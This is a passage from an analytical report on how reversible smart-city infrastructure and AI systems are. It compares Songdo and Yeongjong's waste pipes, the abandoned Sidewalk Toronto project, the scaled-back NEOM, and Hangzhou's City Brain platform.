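The clearest evidence on what happens when a city does not use its pipes comes from Yeongjong, the sister district on the airport island. Its network is bigger than Songdo's older one, with 70.4 km of pipe, four stations and about 790 hatches. LH and Incheon's development corporation finished it in December 2014 at a cost of 153 billion won. *1530억 들인 영종 크린넷, 10년 넘게 멈췄다… 이번엔 주민에게 '운영비 폭탄'?* (이, 2026) reports that the network has never worked normally. Between 2014 and 2019, LH asked the Authority and the local government 11 times to carry out the joint inspection needed for a handover, but they did not agree. LH asked for handover meetings another eight times in 2021 and 2022.

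The Authority's explanation is that too few people had moved in, according to *인천경제청 "영종하늘도시 입주율 낮아 크린넷 가동 안했다"* (2026), a report in the Korean business daily 이데일리. Both accounts may be true, because a half-empty district produces little rubbish but needs the same fans running, so whoever accepted the network would have run it at a loss.

In October 2023 the parties finally signed an agreement. LH will repair the network and run it for a year, a joint inspection will decide whether it works, and the local government will then take it over. The Authority and the local government will split the running costs equally and the repair costs 75 to 25. Yeongjong will also drop food waste from the system, as Songdo's newer zones did, before its pipes have carried a normal day's rubbish. Workers will replace the food hatches with machines that weigh food waste and charge for it.

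이데일리's *1500억원 들인 영종도 크린넷, 가동 앞두고 주민 반대 '시끌'* (2026) reports that some residents don't want the Yeongjongdo waste network to start at all because they fear breakdowns and higher bills, while LH and the Authority want to go ahead. In September 2026 civic groups called for an audit and an independent comparison with ordinary collection, and said that partial use or closure should be among the options. The 153 billion won already spent can't be recovered, so it is not a reason to run the network. The decision should depend on whether running it from now on would cost less and do less harm than the trucks that already collect the waste.

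The groups' most useful demand is that the government stop requiring developers to install the hatches in new buildings until somebody has shown that the network works. While that requirement stands, every new block adds equipment for a service that doesn't exist, along with owners who have paid for it and may want it to start. This can make the system harder to abandon even though no one uses it.

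The systems in Yeongjong and the newer Songdo zones also give a rough idea of what replacement would cost. Yeongjong's whole system cost about 2.2 billion won per kilometre of pipe, and the one in Zones 6 and 8 about 3.7 billion. At those rates, rebuilding the 20.7 km under Zones 1 and 2 would cost between 45 and 77 billion won. The actual cost could be lower, since the stations already exist, or much higher, since crews would have to dig up finished streets full of other cables. Even if nobody would choose the single-pipe design today, repairing the worn sections is an easy decision at these prices.

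### How far to trust the UN case study

Most of what outsiders can learn about Songdo's software comes from Al Masri's case study, which United for Smart Sustainable Cities, a UN initiative, published in 2026. Al Masri, who works for an engineering consultancy, claims that Songdo's automated systems have cut energy use per person and emergency response times by 30 to 40 per cent each, and congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

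But Al Masri introduces these figures as outcomes "achieved or intended", without marking which are which. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that hosts the study, omits that qualification in its summary and presents the figures as gains. Some of them can't be results yet. He credits drones and better ambulance routes for the faster emergency response, but his timeline has Songdo adopting emergency drones and autonomous ambulances between 2025 and 2027. He also attributes a 40 to 50 per cent cut in water leaks to a monitoring system that the city only started to install in 2023.

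Al Masri compares Songdo's energy figures with those of other cities of similar size, but nearly everything in Songdo is new, and new buildings lose less heat than old ones whatever software controls them. He doesn't estimate how much of the difference comes from AI. He cites no sources for individual figures, and his nine references include the developer's own website.

Al Masri's account of Songdo's waste pipes conflicts with other sources. He writes that the system "eliminates the need for traditional garbage trucks", but Park reports that trucks still collect food waste in Zones 6 and 8, and IBS reports that they collect recycling and large items. In his results section, he claims only that the pipes have reduced reliance on collection vehicles. He also dates the pipes to between 2020 and 2023, which fits only the newer network, since contractors in Zone 4 began work in 2005.

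Al Masri's study is generally favourable in tone, so its admissions deserve more weight. Al Masri acknowledges that many offices are underused, that the systems need constant updates and specialised skills, and that a failure in transport, waste or energy could cause widespread trouble because residents and businesses depend on the technology every day.

### Changing the software

Songdo's software has changed far more than its physical infrastructure. Kim reports that smartphones and nationwide digital services overtook several of the services planners had imagined for the early smart city. People could use smartphones and nationwide services without living in a specially equipped district. The developers could cut back the original services without digging up streets, and the fibre could still be used for later services.

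Songdo has applied AI to traffic, energy and waste since about 2015, and Al Masri lists several choices that should make the AI replaceable. The building and energy systems communicate through BACnet and Modbus, two published standards that equipment from many manufacturers can use. The city also bought modular parts, used open-source software where it could, and periodically reviews its technology to decide what to replace.

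If these choices work as Al Masri describes, a building manager could install another firm's energy software and keep the same pumps and chillers. Published standards help less with the city platform, where changing suppliers also depends on the stored data and the staff. Al Masri gives no example of Songdo replacing a major supplier, so his list describes only an intention to avoid lock-in.

Nobody has tried to remove Songdo's AI either. The waste system gives the best basis for guessing what would happen if someone did. Al Masri writes that AI monitors how full the system is and adjusts collection times to match. The pipes in Zone 4 are older than the AI, so operators could presumably return to a fixed timetable, though they would waste some electricity on half-empty runs. In the terms used earlier, the AI is added-on and the pipes are built-in. The same would apply to the traffic lights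 if someone has kept the old timing plans up to date, but Al Masri does not describe such a fallback.

Rolling back Songdo's AI may become harder. Under Al Masri's timeline, the city would introduce AI-assisted public health systems by 2027 and AI-driven governance, which would allocate resources and deliver public services, between 2028 and 2030. A traffic department can compare queues with and without its software, but it is much less clear what officials would compare, or who would still know how to do the work, after software has been dividing up a budget for several years.

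In July 2026 the Authority began the detailed design of the smart systems for Zone 11-1, Songdo's last development area (조, 2026, *인천경제청, 송도 11-1공구 스마트시티 기반시설 실시설계 착수*). The systems include AI cameras, traffic signal control, cameras that catch speeding and illegal parking, and remote management of street equipment. The design is due in May 2027 and construction by 2028. Until now, when the Authority learned that something in Songdo worked badly, it could do better in the next zone, as it did with the single waste pipe. After Zone 11-1, every correction will have to be made under streets where people already live. Until May 2027, the Authority can still write a manual fallback for the signals and exit terms for the cameras into the design.

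## Why could Sidewalk Toronto be stopped and NEOM be shrunk?

In Songdo, managers could fix a design mistake only in the zones they hadn't built yet. Two other projects changed course before any residents depended on them. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs spent two and a half years planning a waterfront district full of sensors, then left without building it. In Saudi Arabia, the state-controlled company behind NEOM had already dug up a stretch of desert when it postponed its main city until after 2030. Collingridge's dilemma predicts that change is easy at this early stage, but changing course cost the public far less in Toronto than in Saudi Arabia.

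### How Toronto chose a partner

The Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments set up an agency called Waterfront Toronto in 2002 to redevelop the city's old industrial shoreline. Each government appoints four members of its board. Between 2007 and 2009 the agency paid C$68 million for plots at Quayside, a 12-acre (4.8-hectare) site near downtown, according to *Waterfront Toronto* (2021), a report by the Ontario legislature's Standing Committee on Public Accounts. The governments had given the agency control of only 1 per cent of the land it was meant to redevelop, but the purchase later allowed it to refuse proposals for Quayside as an owner.

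In March 2017 the agency advertised for an "innovation and funding partner". The Auditor General of Ontario's *Waterfront Toronto* (2018) found that bidders had six weeks to answer a complex request, although the agency had once allowed ten weeks for a public art project. Sidewalk Labs also received more information beforehand than its rivals. Legislators heard a slightly more favourable account, in which three shortlisted bidders had a further 117 days to write full proposals.

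The first chance to refuse Sidewalk Toronto came in October 2017, but it was a poor one. Three board members had studied the draft agreement for a month and couldn't agree on whether to support it. The chief executive presented it to the board on a Friday, the board approved it on the Monday, and politicians announced the project the next day. The committee through which the three governments oversee the agency had learned the winner's name only five days before the announcement. The agency later told legislators that it should not have brought the board meeting forward.

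*Everyone Left* (Kennedy, 2019), a research brief on maintaining smart cities, criticizes the agency for picking a partner before defining the project, which let the supplier set its own performance standards and appear irreplaceable. This criticism is fair, and a city in that position would have been in trouble if it had signed a construction contract, but the agency had not signed one.

### A contract to write a plan

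In January 2018 the executive committee of Toronto's city council became the next body to consider the project, without having seen the agreement. The Centre for Free Expression's *Mystery on the Waterfront* (2018), a critical account, reports that Denzil Minnan-Wong, the only councillor on the agency's board, warned his colleagues that they would want to know more before approving anything. The committee neither endorsed nor rejected the plan.

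On 31 July 2018 Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs replaced their first agreement with a fuller one, the *Plan Development Agreement* (published in 2020). They would write a master plan together, and Sidewalk Labs would pay for the work, up to US$50 million. Writing and funding the plan gave the company no right to build any of it and no interest in the land. Either side could reject the finished plan in its "sole, absolute and unfettered discretion". If the deal ended, the agency would not have to refund the planning money and could keep using designs made specifically for the site.

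The agreement would also lapse on 30 September 2019 unless both sides had approved the plan or extended the deadline. Most infrastructure stays in place until somebody gathers the votes and money to remove it, whereas the Quayside project would end unless both parties kept agreeing to continue.

Other terms favoured the company. While the agreement lasted, the agency could not discuss conflicting proposals for the site with anyone else. It also had to keep the Quayside plans it sent to the council consistent with those it was writing with Sidewalk Labs. These clauses could have shut out every rival in a thirty-year contract, but they lapsed with the agreement.

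Ontario's auditor general reported in December 2018 that the province had no policy for a smart city of this kind, and that the new agreement might let the project spread across the wider waterfront. She wanted protections in place before any long-term commitment. Two years later, her office found in *Waterfront Toronto* (2020) that the province had made minimal progress on a policy. Toronto was protected in the meantime because the agency owned the land and its contract committed it to very little.

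### The master plan and the retreat

In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the agency and all three governments. It asked the court to cancel the agreements and to declare that they violated Canadians' privacy rights, according to the City of Toronto's *Quayside Update* (2019). The agency replied that there was nothing to object to yet. It told the court in a sworn statement, *Affidavit of Kristina Verner*, that either party could walk away and that nobody had agreed to use any particular technology. Meanwhile, residents organised a protest campaign called #BlockSidewalk.

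The master plan, published that June, ran to more than 1,500 pages and covered 190 acres, about sixteen times the area of Quayside. Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent "urban data trust" to control the data that devices in the neighbourhood collected, and a new public administrator to oversee the district. It also proposed standard mounts for street poles, so crews could swap one firm's sensor for another's. A later council could have replaced those sensors fairly cheaply. Changing the new institutions, and any laws that governments passed to create them, would have taken much longer.

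Some of the proposals, including a shared heating network and a pneumatic waste system, would have been physically hard to undo. The same kind of equipment has caused Songdo a lot of trouble.

City staff had listed the remaining approvals that month, before seeing the plan. The agency's board had to approve the plan before the council could vote on it. Even after the council's approval, the project would still need zoning, building and environmental permits, land deals and road closures. None of the three governments had signed the agreement with Sidewalk Labs, so it did not bind them.

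| Date | Decision | Who could say no | Committed or built by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | First agreement | Agency's board | Up to US$10 million from Sidewalk Labs |
| July 2018 | Agreement to write a plan | Agency's board | Up to US$50 million from Sidewalk Labs, no right to build |
| October 2019 | Terms for continuing | Agency's board or Sidewalk Labs | A finished plan, nothing built |
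| May 2020 | Verdict on the plan | Agency's board or Sidewalk Labs | The same |
| After a yes from the board | City's review of the plan | City council | Never reached |
| After a yes from the council | Permits, land deals, changes to laws | All three governments | Never reached |

Waterfront Toronto used its position in the autumn of 2019. In July, the agency and Sidewalk Labs had moved the deal's expiry date to March 2020, but agreed that it would end earlier if they hadn't settled a set of basic disagreements by 31 October. *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), a letter the agency sent the company two days before that deadline, records what Sidewalk Labs gave up.

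The project shrank to the 12 acres of Quayside. Any expansion would depend on results there, the owners of the other land and further government approvals. The data trust and the public administrator were dropped. Waterfront Toronto would lead on privacy and data, as well as on streets, parks and sewers, and Sidewalk Labs would store and process personal information in Canada under existing law. The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto* adds that Sidewalk Labs opened its worldwide patents to Canadian firms, after first offering only its Canadian patents.

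One of the less noticed terms dealt with rollback by requiring Sidewalk Labs to provide financial security against the risk of any unproven system it put under or along public streets. If the waste pipes had failed, the city could presumably have used that money to repair or replace them. Incheon had no such fund when the problems with Songdo's shared pipe became clear.

### Why Sidewalk Labs left

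In February 2020 the agency approved several large parts of the plan, according to Planetizen's *Sidewalk Labs Cancels Smart City Plans for Quayside on Toronto Waterfront* (2020). The pandemic then delayed the hearings, and the board's decision moved to 20 May. On 7 May Sidewalk Labs gave notice that it was ending the agreement.

Daniel Doctoroff, Sidewalk Labs' chief executive, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" around the world and in Toronto's property market. He wrote that it had become too difficult to make the 12-acre project financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan, as Dezeen's *Sidewalk Labs abandons Toronto smart city during pandemic* reports.

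Critics thought the project was finished before the pandemic. *Sidewalk Labs' Toronto project was dead on arrival* (Hackett, 2020) reports that during a visit to the site in late January, people were already talking about the project as though it were dead. They said Sidewalk Labs had given up too much land and too much control over data and intellectual property. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry and a leading opponent, called what remained "a defanged and mangled mess".

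The two accounts overlap, because Doctoroff's own explanation mentions the 12 acres. World-Architects' *Sidewalk Labs Abandons Quayside Project* reports that the company argued, when it unveiled its plan in 2019, that it would need to build on all 190 acres. The planned freight tunnels, automated vehicles and timber factory made sense only on the larger area, and Quayside was to be the prototype. The October terms therefore removed much of the expected return, and a property slump seven months later may have removed the rest.

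Some evidence counts against the critics. The February approvals suggest that the agency still expected to go ahead, and Doctoroff told Hackett in January that he was very optimistic, though a chief executive in the middle of negotiations would probably say that anyway. But the site's later history suggests that the pandemic was not the whole explanation. The agency began looking for a new developer in March 2021, during the pandemic, and had chosen one by February 2022. Quayside was evidently worth building on, at least for a company that wanted to sell and rent homes. It seems most likely that the October terms left the plan with little room for setbacks, so it could not survive the pandemic.

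In its notice, Sidewalk Labs cited a clause that allowed either side to leave if one of them had refused to approve the plan. The agency's board hadn't voted, so the refusal was presumably the company's own. No public body ever formally rejected Sidewalk Toronto, but the agency's power to refuse made Sidewalk Labs accept terms under which the project was no longer financially viable. The protests and the lawsuit probably helped stop the project too. No court had ruled on the lawsuit when the company left, but the agency wrote that "substantial feedback" from the public had informed the October terms.

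### What is on the site now

The replacement for Sidewalk Toronto is a housing district. The City of Toronto's *Quayside Development Project Update* (2026) describes about 4,700 homes, new streets, waterfront parkland, a possible school and a public library that will open in 2031 at the earliest. The first phase includes about 1,150 market-rate rental homes and 550 affordable ones, which non-profit groups will own and run for 99 years.

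The agency took more care over its contract this time. It negotiated for ten months with the two developers it had picked, Dream and Great Gulf, before the board approved the agreement in December 2022, according to the *Project Team* page on Quayside's website. The agency told the legislators that it should also have negotiated a full agreement with Sidewalk Labs before announcing anything.

Work has started on streets and infrastructure, and CoStar's *Dream takes control of first multifamily phase at Toronto's landmark Quayside development* reports that Dream expected to begin building the first 1,110 homes by the end of 2026. In February 2026 the developers reorganised the project to build the rental homes first and the condominium towers later, because the housing market had changed. Doctoroff was therefore right that the site carries a property risk, but the new developers could respond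 by changing the order of the buildings. Sidewalk Labs' plan was much harder to trim because its innovations depended on one another and on a larger area.

### The city in the desert

NEOM, which Saudi Arabia announced in 2017, was meant to cover an area about the size of Belgium. The country's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, controls NEOM's developer, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. NEOM's centrepiece was The Line, a planned pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) cites one projection that The Line would have cost more than $1 trillion.

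NEOM's planners called it a "cognitive city", in which AI would use data from residents' daily lives to anticipate what they needed. It would have been a strong example of built-in AI. The plan had no cars, and The New Arab's *As NEOM downsizes where do MbS's other Saudi mega-projects stand?* (2026) describes lifts and trains carrying people everywhere. If software ran the lifts and trains, residents would have had no ordinary streets to fall back on when the software failed. Some of the equipment didn't exist, including a train that could travel the city's whole length in 20 minutes.

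The developer decided what rights residents would have over their data. NEOM's technology company proposed in 2022 that people would choose what to share and receive rewards for sharing it. Ghassemi and Murakami Wood's objection that planners fixed the terms of consent before there was anyone to consent applies fully here. Residents of The Line might have been able to withhold some data, but this is a much weaker right than Torontonians had, because residents could not have voted out the people who decided what the sensors were for. Nobody moved in, so the arrangement has not been tested.

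NEOM's executives once expected 1.5 million residents by 2030. In 2024 they cut the figure to 300,000. By January 2026 The New Arab was citing reports that the first stretch of The Line might be only 2.4 kilometres long. In May, Martin reported that, after a review by a new chief executive, Aiman al-Mudaifer, NEOM had put off further work on The Line until after 2030, along with its beach resorts and new investment in the mountain resort of Trojena. The target was now "up to 100,000 people". The reports of these decisions rely on anonymous sources, and neither NEOM nor the government had confirmed them, according to Domus' *The Line?* (2026). But the governor of the Public Investment Fund had already spoken publicly in April about postponing some NEOM projects.

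The reported reasons for shrinking NEOM are all about money or engineering, and none of the reports mentions surveillance or AI as a reason. Martin lists widening budget deficits, less foreign investment than the government had hoped, and doubts about whether some projects could work. War with Iran then hurt business confidence further. The New Arab adds the remote site, which had almost no roads, railways or ports nearby when work began, and an estimate that Trojena's costs had risen by more than $10 billion.

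If anything, NEOM is now more committed to AI than before. It has put off the part of its plan in which AI would have watched over residents, and is spending on the part that sells space and power to the AI industry. It plans to spend about $3 billion on Oxagon, its industrial district, where the port has become more valuable since the Strait of Hormuz closed. It is also adding power, water and data connections there to attract data centre developers, and has signed an agreement with the Saudi data centre firm DataVolt.

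### What it cost to stop

The Toronto case mostly supports the view that a system is cheapest to remove before it is built. Sidewalk Labs had promised up to US$50 million for planning, and may have spent more, but it could not recover that money from the public. City staff budgeted up to C$800,000 for consultants and temporary staff in 2019. Rebuilding the waste pipes under Songdo's two oldest zones would cost roughly $35 million to $60 million at the rates Incheon has paid for newer ones, which is about what Sidewalk Labs spent to plan and abandon an entire district.

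Stopping at the planning stage is cheap for the public only if someone else pays for the planning. Waterfront Toronto had earlier spent C$28 million designing heating plants for two other neighbourhoods, and cancelled them when the province withdrew its funding. At Quayside it avoided a similar expense by letting the bidder, Sidewalk Labs, pay. The legislators asked whether it was good governance to take money from a company whose plan the agency would then have to judge. The agency answered, correctly, that the arrangement protected taxpayers, but the arrangement also gave Sidewalk Labs a large say in the plan's contents.

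Toronto also lost time. The agency announced Sidewalk Labs as its partner in 2017, and nine years later the first homes were only about to go up, although part of that delay had nothing to do with the company. The city lost the chance to test the ideas, too. It might have learned something useful from building a few blocks with the new sensors and a financial guarantee for removing them, though this would have cost more than stopping.

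NEOM stopped before it had residents but well after construction had begun. Press reports in late 2025 put its spending at $50 billion or more, though without an official breakdown of how much went into The Line. Contractors had driven piles and dug long trenches for it, and Martin reports that NEOM is now redesigning the towers, so much of that work may be useless. Saudi authorities had also evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from villages on the land, and postponing the city does not give them their homes back.

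In both places, the public spending that kept its value was on things that didn't depend on the original plan. Sidewalk Labs had made most of its money conditional on the three governments paying C$1.25 billion for flood protection along the Toronto waterfront. The governments went ahead with it, and the flood protection was still useful after the company left. Waterfront Toronto's *The Next Wave* (2026) reports that 174 hectares are now protected and ready for development, with a large new park already open. NEOM's port is useful to shipping whether or not anyone lives in The Line, but the trenches dug for The Line have value only if somebody builds it.

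At Quayside, the agency, the company, the council and two higher governments could each have blocked the plan at some point, and most of the debate took place in public. At NEOM, the crown prince chairs the developer and his government funds it, which can make a reversal quick. The Saudi finance minister said in 2025 that the government would defer or cancel a project "without blinking". But people who objected to The Line's sensors had no vote, hearing or contract deadline they could use to force a change.

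The Toronto agreement has ended and other developers are preparing to build on the land, whereas NEOM has only postponed The Line. If oil revenue recovers after 2030 and engineers can make the design work, the crown prince could restart it with the same sensors and terms of consent, because none of the reported reasons for the delay involved either.

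## How changeable are China's city brains?

Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people in eastern China, has run its City Brain for ten years and, unlike Toronto or NEOM, has had to make changes while people were using the system. City Brain consists of a shared city platform, AI programs that use its data, and a command centre where staff work with the results. Hangzhou added it to streets and departments that already worked, so it should be easier to remove than a system that planners designed a new city around. But although the AI models have been easy to change, the shared platform underneath them has become harder to stop using.

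### From traffic to a shared platform

Hangzhou had about 2.6 million cars in 2016, more per resident than any other provincial capital in China, according to *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report for the UN's housing and cities agency. Its principal author, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud, the e-commerce group's computing business, and helped start the City Brain. He calls data a new kind of infrastructure, as important to a city as its power supply. The City Brain's traffic pilot began in April 2016, according to China Daily's *Tech savvy Hangzhou tries out new city brain*.

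By 2018, Hangzhou's city brain had access to the city's surveillance cameras and to data from 26 city management systems, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018). It had also spread from traffic to health care, tourism, environmental protection and policing. By 2020 it covered 11 fields, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to support ‘city brain’ plan with legislation* (2020).

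*Urban management in authoritarian China* (Tsai, Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of how the platform works, based on interviews with ten local officials and three scholars between June 2020 and May 2022. A leading group headed by the city's party secretary or mayor sets the direction. A data bureau collects raw data from departments into a shared database, and programs turn it into information that departments can use. In some fields, such as traffic and disease control, a special team from several departments then acts on it.

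Departments have a strong reason to keep sending data. In Hangzhou, 101 departments and localities upload it, and the amount each uploads counts in its officials' annual appraisals. The mayor criticises the heads of those that upload too little, which harms their chances of promotion.

Specialist companies write the programs and maintain the equipment, but most of the data comes from the city's own departments and utilities. Tsai and colleagues' interviewees said that data from private firms, including Alibaba, was only supplementary because companies define and calculate things differently. So if a contractor left, the city would keep most of its data but might lose people who understand the code.

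The division of work between software and people varies by task. For example, car parks at West Lake, the city's main tourist attraction, have removed their barriers and drivers pay after they leave, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2022). The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each service worked before.

| Task | What the software does | What people do | If the platform went down |
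|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Coordinates green lights along main roads | Choose the roads and the goals | Signals could use stored timing plans, if engineers had kept them current |
| Road accidents | Identifies vehicles from camera footage and calls out the emergency services | Treat the injured and clear the road | Drivers would phone the police |
| Older people living alone | Alerts a social worker if someone's electricity use drops sharply | Visit and check | Social workers would rely on their own rounds |
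| Parking at West Lake | Charges drivers after they leave | Set the prices | Cars could leave, but the city would collect nothing |

Parking is the only one of these tasks where the city has clearly removed the old equipment. To go back, it would have to reinstall the barriers or hire attendants.

### How much has it helped traffic?

If the City Brain has greatly reduced congestion, drivers would lose a lot of time if it were switched off. China Daily reports city officials' claim that Hangzhou was among China's three most congested cities in 2015 and ranked 48th within a year of the pilot's start. But the dates make it unlikely that the AI caused this. In September 2018, the city government was still saying that it would put the system into use by the end of that year. Alibaba launched the version that could cover all 420 square kilometres of the urban area that September, according to the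 Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019). A pilot on some roads could hardly have moved the whole city 45 places. A city's ranking also improves when traffic gets worse elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues make a more careful claim, that the number of cars has grown by 65 per cent since the City Brain began while the city's congestion index has stayed about the same. However, people who buy cars don't necessarily drive them at rush hour. In two Chinese cities covered by the same report, only a tenth of all cars were on the road at peak times in 2020. Wang and colleagues also report that the average time to send police to an accident and deal with it fell from about 20 minutes to under five. These are insiders' figures, since Wang Jian started the project and Hangzhou's data bureau contributed to the report.

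Tsai and colleagues, citing an article in the *People's Daily*, write that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day before 2016. This widely repeated figure is almost certainly wrong, because the city had about nine million residents at the time and one in sixty would have had to be on traffic duty each day.

Several other things could have reduced congestion. Hangzhou limits driving by number plate and by zone, a policy assessed in *The Rationality Assessment and Optimization of the Graded Traffic Restricted Zone* (Feng, Peng and Guo). Its metro opened in 2012 and had more than 500 km of track ten years later. In *Subways and Road Congestion*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues studied 45 launches of subway lines in China. They compared speed changes on roads near each new line with those on other roads over the same period, and found that rush-hour speeds near the line rose by about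 4 per cent in the first year.

*Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, a 2025 case study of the traffic system by Guo and Leong, university researchers in Malaysia, is more independent than the city's own figures. It finds that average traffic efficiency improved on the pilot roads and that emergency response times fell markedly. Without similar roads for comparison, the study can't separate the AI's effect on traffic efficiency from that of the metro or the driving limits. The emergency result is easier to believe because the system directly turns the lights green ahead of an ambulance. The city reported that this cut seven minutes from the average emergency trip in tests in the Xiaoshan district. But cities have done this with simpler equipment for decades, so Hangzhou could probably keep much of this benefit without the City Brain.

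Computer scientists have also published many results for traffic-signal AI in "Hangzhou", but these don't measure the City Brain. *CityLight* (2024) explains that the Hangzhou in those papers is a standard test network of 16 junctions in one part of the city that researchers use to compare programs in simulation.

Hangzhou could measure for itself how much the AI helps by matching groups of similar junctions and switching each group between the AI and its stored timing plans in alternate weeks. Drivers might lose some time, but the city would also find out whether the stored plans work as a fallback.

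### A new model on the same platform

On 31 March 2025 Hangzhou launched City Brain 3.0, which added DeepSeek-R1, a language model that a local company had released only ten weeks earlier and that is free to download. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes several assistants in the new version, including a virtual police officer that helps residents apply for household registration, one that answers questions about medical insurance, and one that gives advice on sleep disorders and had already served 1.8 million users. A separate system for monitoring geological surveys had issued 2,434 risk alerts on 1,743 projects, but the article doesn't report how many were correct.

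The speed of this change suggests that the model is one of the easiest parts of the City Brain to replace. Because anyone can download R1, the city can run it on its own computers, keep the old version, and return to it if a newer one performs worse. DeepSeek can't withdraw the downloaded model. To change models, engineers would have to adjust each assistant's instructions and retest its answers, but they wouldn't have to collect the data again or rewire any streets.

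The same launch made the platform harder to leave. Hangzhou now has more than ten AI assistants and 45 public safety applications, according to Wang and colleagues. Each new one gives another department a reason to stay on the platform, an example of the increasing returns that Arthur described. Businesses rely on the platform too. One service, Qinqing Online, checks subsidy claims against government data and pays them almost at once. By the end of 2021 it had paid 16 billion yuan (roughly $2.5 billion) to 330,000 companies and about a million employees, Huanqiu reports. Without the shared data, officials would have to check each claim by hand.

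Hangzhou has also written the platform into local law. The city's legislators adopted the Hangzhou Ordinance on City Brain-Empowered Urban Governance in October 2020, the province approved it a month later, and it took effect in 2021. Article 3 defines the City Brain as both a digital system and "modern urban infrastructure". Article 5 requires the city government to include it in the economic and social development plan. Wang and colleagues write that the ordinance made data sharing between departments, previously optional, a legal duty. To leave the platform, Hangzhou would presumably have to amend the ordinance, again with the province's approval, as well as change the software.

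Article 4 lists six principles, including integrated planning, convenience for the public and businesses, and "security controllability". "Security controllability" might cover keeping the system under human control, but none of the six deals with replacing the platform or leaving it. Some offline services still remain, such as the in-person application that residents must make for their first annual park pass.

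Other cities, such as Hefei, the capital of neighbouring Anhui province, are moving in the same direction. The Hefei government's *合肥市“城市大脑”建设行动方案（2024-2025年）* (2024) called for departments to build new information systems on the shared platforms of the city and province wherever possible, and to move existing systems onto them in stages. More than half of new systems were to use the platform's ready-made tools by 2025. Sharing platforms saves money and avoids duplicate databases, but fewer services can run if the platform fails, and a department that wants to leave has no system of its own to return to.

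### The people behind the hotline

People still do much of the work, for example on Hangzhou's 12345 hotline, which takes residents' complaints and questions for the government. The hotline began in 1999, and the city merged 75 other non-emergency lines into it in 2016 and 2021. In 2024 it took 8.63 million requests, according to Zheng (2026), a journalist at *China City News*. Operators answered 90 per cent of the calls that reached them. Each operator took 320 more calls than the year before, which added 19.3 hours of work, but the city had no money to expand the service.

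In April 2025 the hotline and a local newspaper group launched an AI assistant called Lingguang Xiaohang, which uses DeepSeek's model to answer questions in the newspaper's app. The hotline's managers describe it as AI first, with people as the backstop. In November 2025, a resident used the app to report that a public bicycle station at a bus terminal had stopped working. The software classified the report as needing a site visit and sent it to the bicycle company, whose staff traced the fault to a power cut. The station was working again the next day.

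The assistant has taken over very little of the work so far. It received 62,314 questions in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the number of requests the hotline took in 2024. It answered 59,370 of them, or about 95 per cent. The city puts its accuracy at 95.2 per cent, which is so close to that share that it may only be the proportion of questions that received any answer.

The assistant is added-on, in the terms used earlier, because the hotline's operators could easily take over if the city switched it off. Their extra calls in 2024 took about 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, the 59,370 questions would give each of the 770 or so operators less than five hours of extra work a year. Zheng gives that staff number in January 2026, nine months after the launch, so the city does not appear to have cut many jobs.

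That could change if the hotline lets its staff shrink as the assistant improves. Budget pressure gives managers a reason to do so. The hotline also uses AI models to write regular reports for party and government leaders on trends in residents' complaints. Officials could stop commissioning those reports at any time, but after a few years they may have nobody left who reads enough complaints to notice a trend. Evidence on automation elsewhere can help show whether people can take back work after a long time away from it.

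### Xiong'an, a city with a digital copy

Xiong'an, a new city about 100 km south of Beijing, comes closest in China to having the platform built in from the start. The Chinese leadership announced it in 2017 to take over some of the capital's functions. Under the plan the central government approved in 2018, builders create a digital copy of the city alongside the physical one, and a computing centre brings the data together.

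A digital copy of a city can serve as a record, a controller or both, so the two roles are easy to confuse. As a record, it stores the position of every pipe, cable and building, so crews know what is under the street and can make later changes more easily. If the city stopped updating it, services would continue, although repairs would slowly become harder. Once software uses the copy to control traffic or energy, switching the copy off could interrupt those services unless the local equipment can work alone.

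Xiong'an has one physical advantage over Songdo. Its builders put many pipes and cables in walk-through utility tunnels, so crews can replace a cable without digging up the road. A state-owned company also leads the construction, which avoids much of the split ownership that kept Britain's old coal wagons running. But the city's digital systems are a showpiece of national policy, and local managers are unlikely to drop them without approval from higher officials.

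### Who can order a change

In Toronto, several public bodies could have stopped Sidewalk Labs' plan. In a Chinese city, the party secretary, the mayor and the leading group they run make the main decisions about the city brain. They can order a change quickly, but their superiors judge them partly on how well they carry out central policy, which has favoured these systems. Xi Jinping visited Hangzhou's City Brain command centre in March 2020 and praised it.

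The central leadership can also order cuts. In August 2024 the party and government issued rules against "formalism", their word for work that officials do for show. The rules require local authorities to clear out and merge the apps they impose on junior officials, and to control the building of new ones. In *给政务APP“瘦身”,有效减轻基层负担*, a commentary for the *People's Daily* website, Lin mentions officials who had to check in on more than 20 government apps a day, and blames easy approval and superiors' desire for digital achievements. China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) quotes an earlier commentary in a party journal that had already called such technology an "added burden" on local staff.

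The campaign had some effect. An official in a southern city told China Newsweek (2025) that the number of apps they had to use had fallen from five or six to one or two. The official's office also stopped ranking staff by the points they earned on the apps. Teachers in one city in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, no longer have to use apps that aren't on an approved list. But some officials said the effort to remove formalism had created new kinds of it.

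SCMP's *China's local governments shut down social media accounts as budgets shrink* reports that agencies have closed accounts, apps and websites because of funding cuts and staff shortages, and that the national internet regulator has ordered them to clear out "zombie" accounts. These closures affected peripheral government services, not city brains. Merging apps may even strengthen the central platforms, because the surviving services need a platform to run on.

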